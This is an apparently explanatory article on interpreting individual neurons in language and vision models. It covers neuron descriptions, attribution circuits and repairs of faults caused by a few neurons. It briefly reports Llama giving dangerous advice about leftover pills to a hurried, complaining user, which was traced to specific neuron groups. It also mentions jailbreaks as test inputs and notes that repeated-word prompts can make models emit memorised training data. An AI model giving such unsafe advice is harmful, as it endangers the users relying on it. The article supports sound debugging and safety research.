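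Choi and colleagues also reported two problems for debugging. Some neurons contributed heavily to a particular answer even though their activations were well below the range their descriptions covered. And some "Bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. An engineer who searched the database for religion would find these neurons, but their descriptions would not help explain what they were doing in an answer about arithmetic.

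### Ninety per cent of poles

Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. In Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of these poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. That is a far higher share than the evidence above would suggest. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

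The share with a single function is higher if we count poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides) rather than whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one function on each side. Most of those neurons would still have two functions, such as one for the east coast and one for the Pacific Northwest. Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs push the model in opposite directions and should be described separately, but an engineer who ablates a neuron removes both poles.

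The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show a fifty-fold improvement. OpenAI's 1.7% came from automatic descriptions of an old model. Cammarata's 90% rests on a judgement about whether a pole's different uses belong together, made with better tools and much closer inspection. The inspection sometimes made a clear difference. For example, the Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated uses until Cammarata noticed that it was often active when the next word was "boat". A tool that looked only at the preceding text had missed this. But, as with the retrained InceptionV1, Cammarata's own team made the judgement, and Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary. *LLMs are not already clean* promises a labelling study to test the 90%, which would be more useful than further argument about the definition.

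### What Goodfire measured

Tigges and colleagues published firmer numbers on the claim in November 2026. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, has a commercial interest in the answer. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called "experts", instead of the usual single large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

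In the first test, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations as the model processed each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If a few strong activations account for nearly all of the neurons' effect, describing only those may be enough. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. This helps justify describing strong activations, but earlier descriptions were based on only about twenty passages, while the top 3% covers 300 million tokens in a collection of 10 billion.

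A small average rise in loss can hide serious damage to a few tokens, and those could be the ones that determine the answer. Suppose the loss starts at 2.0, so that a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If the damage is spread equally over every token, the probability of the right next token falls from about 13.5% to 12.8%, which is too small a change to notice. But if all the damage falls on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, and the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 330.

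Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a related complaint that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, yet the loss looked acceptable on the usual scale. A given rise in loss is also much worse for a good model than for a bad one. Bushnaq's estimate was about a different intervention, so it can't be used to convert Goodfire's 2.9% into lost ability, but it suggests that scores on difficult tasks should be reported alongside the loss.

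The second test was detection. Goodfire's AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after experimenting on it, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. A description that is too broad can easily pass this test. For example, a neuron that fires only on tennis scores might be described as "sport". If half the passages contain tennis scores and the rest are random, with one in twenty of those about some other sport, a judge that relies on the description will be right 97.5% of the time. Testing it on passages about golf and football would expose the mistake. Choi and colleagues had already found that steering needs this kind of precision, because anyone who changes a neuron's activation has to know about the related contexts where the neuron isn't involved.

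The third test, simulation, is better than the old correlation because it weighs errors by how much they affect the model's output. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations and measured the damage to the model's predictions. They then put back activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description alone. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and the best possible replacement undid 80, a score of 73% would mean that the simulated activations undid about 58. But the test covers only strong activations, and it gives little evidence about replacing thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once, when small errors could compound.

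Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection had. This would be unlikely if the descriptions merely fitted the examples. But the test shows only that one kind of text makes a neuron fire strongly, and doesn't rule out other kinds.

When Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's uses by its role in circuits, most neurons had a single group or one that clearly dominated, and the rest had a few. One neuron that is mostly used for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description for ordinary use could omit the tornadoes without much harm, but the rare role may be the one that matters for safety.

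*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes roughly this objection, which is the BERT problem on a larger scale. Interpretability is meant to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, so results on ordinary text are the least informative. testingthewaters asks Goodfire to test its descriptions on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on "glitch tokens", rare strings that make models behave strangely. The post also proposes that an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

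### Larger models, smaller shares, more neurons

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the same limit Goodfire used. In all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smaller model to 21.5% in the larger one. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

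| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The four families differ a great deal, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from Gemma alone, but the direction is the same in all of them. Explaining one narrow behaviour can take far fewer neurons than these totals, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features.

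Goodfire's 92.2% also leaves out some neurons, according to the reply. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router picks, and Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. With its neurons included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all of them together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss, which is still sparser than any of the Gemma models.

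Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so a neuron can appear to respond to very few things because the others never reach it. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent selectivity came from this routing. Nobody has yet tested for this effect in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

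### From what fires a neuron to what it writes

All the descriptions so far start from the text that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead start from what a neuron's output vector pushes the model to say. They describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the vector fixes what the neuron does and the context determines whether and how strongly it acts.

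Because reading an output vector directly through the model's final matrix works poorly for early neurons, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced at Anthropic in July 2026. The J stands for Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of how much each output of a function changes when one nudges each input. For each layer, the J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one matrix, J, that captures how a small change at that layer typically alters the model's final state. A neuron's output vector w then gets a score for every token:

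 token scores = U × J × w

where U is the matrix that turns the final state into scores for the next token. As a toy example, suppose that the residual stream has two numbers, and that at the end the first promotes "cat" and the second promotes "John". An early neuron writes (1, 0), which read directly means "cat". But if later layers typically turn that change into (0, 2), the J-lens gives the reading "John", which is what the neuron ends up doing.

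The J-lens gives a typical effect, which may differ from the effect in a particular sentence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy values at some positions in the text corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The lens also captures only what a model could put into words, which is less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a forum comment by Viswanath. In a small experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Viswanath injected only the part of a concept's vector that the lens doesn't capture. The model's output denied any injection, yet the probability of the concept's word rose greatly. A neuron's J-lens reading could miss effects of this kind.

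The "John" neuron from the previous section, which fires for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, is number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is the clearest case for looking at outputs, because Transluce's automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice the model always subtracts its output vector, and the reversed vector promotes "John". Reading the output vector without checking the sign would give the wrong answer.

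Shone and Dunlap put the cases where a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once at about 1% or fewer. Their count treats "John" as one concept because it is one word, although the apostle and the program share only the name. That is the right way to count for predicting the model's next word, but deciding whether a neuron is about hacking or religion still requires the list of contexts that make it fire.

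Shone and Dunlap's other main finding is that most layers encode concepts in much the same way. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the moved output usually still promoted the words for its original concept, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports. An engineer can therefore search most layers for neurons that promote "John" and compare them directly, without a separate dictionary for each layer. This is convenient for studying facts, which usually depend on many neurons spread over several layers.

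## Tracing why a model gave an answer

An engineer debugging a language model usually starts with a bad answer. With automatic descriptions of neurons, the engineer can work backwards from that answer by listing the neurons that were active, reading what each one responds to, and suppressing some of them to see whether the answer changes. In 2024 Transluce released Monitor, an interface for doing this with the organisation's descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

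### Bible verses and decimals

In Monitor's best-known example, Llama answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and Monitor showed that neurons for Bible verses and dates were active. These neurons may explain the error, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. When Transluce suppressed them, Llama gave the right answer.

The Bible neurons contributed to the wrong answer, but they may not have been the main cause. Suppose the model gives "9.11" a score of 5.0 and "9.8" a score of 4.6. Removing anything that contributes more than 0.4 to that gap will reverse the answer. The Bible neurons might contribute that much, but so might neurons that have nothing to do with verses. The labels could also be misleading. Choi and colleagues found "Bible" neurons that were active on unrelated text, so these might be number neurons whose strongest examples happen to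 be verses.

An engineer could check the verse explanation's predictions. A model that orders decimals like verses should wrongly compare 9.8 and 9.11 but correctly compare 9.8 and 9.81, because 9.81 is larger in both orderings. Suppressing the neurons should fix the first comparison without changing the second. If the edited model starts saying that 9.8 is larger than 9.81, the edit has only replaced a preference for longer numbers with a preference for shorter ones. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a fix unless the test includes both kinds of pair. The engineer could also suppress equally active neurons with unrelated labels to see whether that works just as well.

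In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement, a user described a similar fix. Llama had said there were no Rs in "berry". Monitor showed clusters of neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressing them led Llama to count two Rs. The labels suggest that Llama misread "Rs", which an engineer can test without changing the model by asking how often the letter R appears in the word. If the rewording works, the labels were a source of a good hypothesis, and the engineer can fix the error by asking a clearer question.

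### From activity to contribution

A neuron can be very active and still have little effect on the answer, for example because a later layer cancels what it writes. Ablating neurons one at a time would settle the matter, but the model has hundreds of thousands of them and each one acts at every token. Attribution estimates all of their effects at once. Arora and colleagues use a method called RelP. For a pair of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", it works like this:

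1. Choose a number to explain, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record how much each neuron's activation differs between them.
3. Make a linearised copy of the model for the first prompt. Where the model applies a nonlinear function, the copy multiplies by whatever constant gives the same result on this prompt. SiLU turns 3 into 2.86, for instance, so the copy multiplies by 0.95.
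4. Compute each neuron's gradient in the copy, which is how much the chosen number changes per unit of change in the activation.
5. Multiply the two:

 attribution = change in activation × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 4 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and its gradient is 0.2, its attribution is (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.6. This means the neuron's change adds an estimated 0.6 to the lead of "are" over "is". When there is no second prompt to compare with, RelP measures the change from zero, which here gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

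The linearised copy matters because an ordinary gradient describes only tiny changes. SiLU's output is −0.28 at an input of −1.28, but its curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient assigns no credit to whatever produced that input. The copy uses a slope of 0.22, which matches the change in output over the whole step from zero to −1.28. RelP also halves the gradient where a gated neuron multiplies its two inputs. Otherwise, each input would get full credit for the product, and the neuron's contribution would be counted twice.

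However, RelP misses any effect a neuron has on the answer by redirecting attention. This is because the copy freezes the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. If Llama misjudged 9.11 because it compared the wrong digits, a RelP trace could miss the neurons responsible.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The neurons with the highest attributions form a candidate circuit. Since attribution is only an estimate, Arora and colleagues test the circuit on the original model, using mean ablation. Let m be the number to explain, here the lead of the right verb over the wrong one. Two scores compare the circuit with the whole model:

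 faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

 completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour by itself. Lower completeness scores are better, and a score of 0 means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour. If the lead is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with no neurons, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.7 without it, faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5 = 0.94 and completeness is 0.2 / 3.5 = 0.06.

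Both scores are necessary because models often have more than one group of neurons that can do the same job. If two groups can each make the verb agree with its subject, either group alone will have a faithfulness near 1. Removing one leaves the other working, so completeness will also be near 1. An engineer who edits only the first group will then see no change.

Arora and colleagues computed these scores for four kinds of sentence, including some with another noun between subject and verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find the neurons and another 40 to test them. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

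### Why neurons had looked dense

Earlier studies concluded that circuits made of neurons were far larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues say this is partly because those studies measured the output of the MLP block instead of the neurons' activations.

A neuron with an activation of 4 and the output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) adds (2, −2, 2, 2) to the residual stream. Keeping this effect takes one number if the circuit consists of activations, but four if it consists of output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and most neurons write to many of them. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

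The rest of the gap came from the attribution method. Earlier work used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between two activation values. It is noisy in deep models and took ten backward passes in this set-up, while RelP takes one. With RelP, neurons were about as sparse as SAE features. The advantage of activations over outputs also held in two Gemma 2 models.

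This corrects the case against neurons on the size of circuits, but not on how readable they are. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", the neuron with the largest attribution at the subject noun has two automatic descriptions. One mentions the Portuguese word "podem" and the other "direct references to objects or concepts". When Arora and colleagues looked at the neuron's strongest examples themselves, they found that its negative side responds to plural subjects such as "they". An engineer who searched the descriptions for "plural" would not have found it.

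### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens. From these they picked by hand 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups. The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found in a Claude model using a learned dictionary of features.

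| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that call for a capital | Yes |
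| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", in one case | Yes |

Steering changed the top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fit the groups' names. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. This is good evidence for the two-step explanation, since a direct link from Dallas to Austin would have no separate Texas step to disturb.

However, the test was lenient, because Arora and colleagues chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group. A multiplier of −4 reverses a neuron's effect and makes it four times as strong, which may put the model in a state it never normally reaches. The group names also overstate how specific the groups are. One of the two "Dallas" neurons is mainly about Houston, so the name describes the group's role in this question, not what its neurons respond to in general. Suppressing the group to fix a fault about Dallas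 would probably also cause problems with Houston.

A test of one neuron is more convincing. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, is described as responding to "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same kind. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. The changes in activation were modest, the effect repeated across questions, and the new answer is what we would expect if the model had completed the first step and skipped the second.

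### What the trace leaves out

The diagram shows 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons, leaving out 91% of them. A reader can follow it, but people chose those 23 partly because they made sense, so the diagram is weak evidence that the rest of the circuit makes sense too. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

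They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every task's circuits at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so their activity gives little information about Dallas in particular, but they can still cause a fault. An engineer tracing a wrong answer should keep them in until there is a reason to remove them.

Which number a trace explains matters even more for debugging. The Dallas trace used the sum of the top five scores. A neuron that raises all five by 1 adds 5 to that sum but doesn't affect which token wins. The trace would drop a neuron that raises "Austin" by 1 and lowers its closest rival by 1, because the sum stays the same, even though Austin's lead grows by 2. To find out why a model preferred 9.11 to 9.8, one should trace the difference between the two answers' scores, as the verb experiments did.

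A direct comparison suggests that neurons are still harder to interpret than features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced how a small Gemma model answered 100 questions about capitals, once with neurons and once with the features of a transcoder, a learned dictionary that imitates an MLP block. A language model then described each unit and grouped related ones, placing 60.2% of the features in a group but only 21.6% of the neurons. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the neuron traces kept about 150 units each and the feature traces about 45, so the neuron traces included more low-ranked units. They also had slightly more grouped units, 32 per trace against 27. But some neuron traces lacked the most important group, such as the Vermont group that appeared only among the features for the question about Burlington.

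The same study also looked at about 200 addition problems, again using transcoder features, and only 12 of 1,885 groups had labels that described a step in the calculation. The others had labels such as "digit tokens" or "year digits". The labels still did well in automatic tests, where a judge picked out the right member of a group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A label can do well in these tests if it fits its group, even if it doesn't explain the answer.

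Arora and colleagues did find neurons that take part in addition, but with a different method. They ran 10,000 sums and searched for neurons whose attribution separated, for example, sums ending in 7 from all the others. For every final digit, they found a neuron whose attribution correctly ranked a random sum ending in that digit against a random sum that didn't at least 90% of the time. So Llama has neurons that track the last digit of a sum, though someone who relied on the neurons' descriptions might have seen only dates or currency. Researchers should run the same kind of search on the "Bible verse" neurons in the decimal example before deciding what those neurons were doing there.

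*Do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project that took about 20 hours, supports selecting neurons by their causal effect before trying to interpret them. It did this in Gemma-2-2B and found that comparing the selected neurons' activations across prompts often revealed a consistent role.

### Automating the trace

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-picking with an automatic procedure. For each neuron in a trace, ADAG records which words in the prompt activated it and which possible answers it raised or lowered. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, combining the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The harmonic mean therefore keeps apart neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions. Language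 models then describe each group.

On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a single group to zero usually had little effect. But zeroing a group that promotes capitals made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing a "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These results are stronger evidence for the two steps than the original steering, because nobody picked the neurons for their descriptions and the intervention only removed activity. People still chose the number of groups, which was 64.

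ADAG's second case is closer to practical debugging. In it, a user in a hurry complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills. Llama gave dangerous advice in 28% of replies. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 rewordings of the prompt, formed 20 groups of neurons, and removed or doubled each group's activity on the original prompt.

| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful replies with group removed | Harmful replies with group doubled |
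|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups plausibly explain the failure. The word "pills" activates neurons that steer the model towards safe advice, while "ridiculous" activates neurons that steer it away from such advice. Across the rewordings, harmful replies were also less common when the first group contributed more, and more common when the second group contributed more.

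The last two labels would mislead an engineer because they suggest the opposite of what happened. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, while removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The zero for "urgent medication reminders" may not be a repair, since Arora and colleagues think that group handles following instructions in general. Removing the "pills" group raised incoherent replies from 5% to 21%, so part of its effect was to make the model less able to answer at all.

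An engineer could have discovered the effect of "ridiculous" by deleting the word. The neurons also provide a clue to why the word matters, and a way to look for the same mechanism in prompts that don't contain it. To show that the neurons are useful beyond this prompt, someone would need to test whether the two groups behave the same way in other medical conversations.

Each of these traces explains either a single short answer or the moment just before a reply begins. A model that works on a task for hours makes a long series of choices, and each would need its own trace. Vincent Huang of Transluce said in October 2026 that tools of this kind had been insufficient for complex behaviours. His view deserves some weight because Transluce built Monitor.

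### Training a model to be traceable

Another response to tangled circuits is to train models with simpler ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

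The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model, searching for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

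In the most impressive result, Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict that a model would fail on long nested lists, a fault nobody had reported. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which could fall below the threshold for a nested list. The full model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A confirmed prediction like this is much better evidence than a plausible account of an answer people already knew.

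Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher roughly a day. The team also trained sparse models to mirror existing ordinary ones, which would avoid having to replace the ordinary models, but those results are preliminary.

A replication in the Anthropic Fellows Program confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these look interpretable. But it also found a more basic problem, which is that pruning could produce circuits for things the model doesn't do. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would learn this rule from ordinary text, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she",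 needed about 10 parts.

Pruned circuits could also get the right answers for the wrong reason. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", matching Leo. If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by choosing the opposite of Mia's gender and ignoring Leo. Pruning often found circuits that failed whenever both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those sentences. Someone studying such a circuit would learn about a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

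This replication set the removed parts to zero, while OpenAI had set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The nested-list prediction also held in the full model, so at least that circuit captured something real. But the replication shows that a circuit can be small, readable and good at the task without being faithful, because pruning searches directly for parts that together produce the right answer.

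RelP has less of this risk because it ranks neurons by their estimated effect in the intact model. Some risk remains because the faithfulness score ablates hundreds of thousands of neurons at once, and the resulting errors can cancel out. One safeguard is to ablate many different random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant neurons and check that the answer stays the same each time. Another is to test on sentences built differently from those used to find the neurons. The 40 held-out pairs in the verb experiments follow the same templates as the original 300, so a circuit that depended on a quirk of those templates would still pass.

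## Repairing faults caused by a few very strong neurons

The circuits in the previous section contain hundreds of neurons, most of which contribute only a little to an answer. In each of the three cases below, by contrast, researchers traced a known fault to a few dozen neurons at most, and reduced or removed the fault without retraining the model.

### An early repair

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns alongside a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Some of the GAN's images had obvious artifacts. For each of the 512 units in one layer, the team displayed the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most. They spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units whose images looked wrong, then set those units to zero.

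The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image classifier has processed both, and lower is better. The repair reduced it from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for images generated with the random units zeroed.

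The random control makes this convincing, but the scores exaggerate the benefit to ordinary users. Bau and colleagues computed the distance on 10,000 images that strongly activated the 20 units, which were the images most in need of repair. The fix was also easy because those units weren't important to the generator. When the team tried to erase objects from pictures of conference rooms in the same way, most of the people and curtains disappeared, but the tables and chairs only shrank.

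### Stray tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. It adds another token, called CLS, whose final vector summarises the whole image. An attention map shows how much the CLS token draws on each patch, and people use these maps to see which parts of an image the model relies on. In many models, the maps have bright spots on blank sky or plain walls. The tokens at those spots have a very high norm, meaning their vectors are unusually long.

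Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, proposed that the model uses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. But this fix requires retraining the model from scratch.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add a register to a finished model. They first located the neurons responsible:

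1. They tracked the largest patch norm through the network on 1,000 images. In OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, the outliers appeared after the MLP block of layer 6.
2. They marked every patch whose norm exceeded a threshold, which was 75 for OpenCLIP.
3. They averaged each earlier neuron's activation over the marked patches and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages.

Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. To move an outlier, they copy each register neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. Suppose a register neuron's activations on four patches are 0.1, 0.2, 9 and 0.1, and the third patch is blank sky. If they choose an extra token outside the image, the edit sets the activation to 9 on that token and 0 on all four patches. In the later layers, the extra token is then the outlier. They could also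 place outliers inside the image in any pattern, including a heart.

Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when the team gave them the register neurons' high activations. So the effect depends on a neuron's output vector as well as its activation. Register neurons have output vectors with unusually large values in a few particular coordinates.

DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, has a version with trained registers to compare the repair against. The repair edited 45 neurons.

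| Test | Original DINOv2 | Trained registers | Register added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| Finding objects, VOC 2012 | 36.8% | 60.2% | 57.9% |
| Finding objects, COCO 20k | 25.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Outlining objects and surfaces, ADE20k (overlap score) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Estimating depth, NYUv2 (error, lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |

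The edit achieved at least 90% of the gain from retraining on finding objects. In OpenCLIP, however, it barely improved the score on this task (30.8% before and 30.9% after on VOC 2007), although the attention maps overlapped better with the objects in the images.

Cleaner maps are useful for debugging even when the model's scores don't improve. When the team added a register to the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, the model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. But the map for a question about "the man closest to us" now showed clearly that the model was using the wrong part of the picture.

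Another of the team's experiments shows why such edits should be compared with simpler methods. Writing a misleading word on an object made CLIP misclassify it in 50.5% of test images. Moving outliers onto the writing erased the information in those patches and cut the rate to 7.5%. But the team first needed a text detector to find the writing, and painting over it instead cut the rate to 7.6%.

### Moving the activity instead of deleting it

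Setting the register neurons to zero, the repair Bau and colleagues used on their artifact units, cut OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. The later layers had learned to rely on an outlier being present somewhere, so the outlier was necessary even though it appeared in an inconvenient place.

Jiang and colleagues then kept the neurons at zero and gave each attention head a fixed pair of vectors to attend to instead. They computed these vectors by averaging the added register's contributions over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. The same vectors worked for every image, so for this task the model needed the outlier but didn't need it to carry information about the particular image. A test that only looked for information would have suggested otherwise, since a probe on the added register in DINOv2 could classify ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy.

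Removing the outliers doesn't solve every problem with where a vision transformer gets its information. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how often the patch most similar to the CLS token lay within the box around the main object. It did so 42.7% of the time for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with trained registers, and 68.4% for ResNet, an older type of network. They argue that high norms are a symptom of how the model is trained. Training rewards the model for labelling the whole image correctly, and background patches are a convenient source of evidence for the label. When they changed how the CLS token gathers information during training, the score rose to 55.1% and the high norms disappeared too.

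It is also unclear how closely bright spots correspond to high norms. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found bright spots in the large DINOv2 model whose tokens didn't have high norms. This may be because they measured norms at the last layer, where Jiang and colleagues had noticed that the outliers shrink. An engineer who checked only that layer could miss the fault.

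The method has needed some adjustment for other models. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) had to apply it repeatedly to SigLIP2, another image-and-text model, because a second pattern of outliers appeared after the first repair. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) reports that the standard method reduced outliers in DINOv2 only modestly, and that a modified version reduced them more.

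### When a model can't keep repeating a word

Some language models, when asked to repeat a word many times, eventually stop and produce unrelated text, which can include memorised training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. The sink is usually the first token in the text. One explanation for sinks is that an attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put the weight somewhere.

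In Llama 2, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so the first attention layer gives it a vector unlike those of later tokens, which mix information from several tokens. Neuron 7890 in an early MLP block responds to this difference and adds a very large vector to the first token. Later layers then attend heavily to that token.

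A long run of one word produces the same signal. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. If ten other tokens come before the run and every token gets equal weight, "poem" makes up half of the average after ten copies and 90% after 90 copies. As the run grows, the output approaches what "poem" would produce if it were the first and only token. Neuron 7890 then fires on the repeated words, and they become sinks too.

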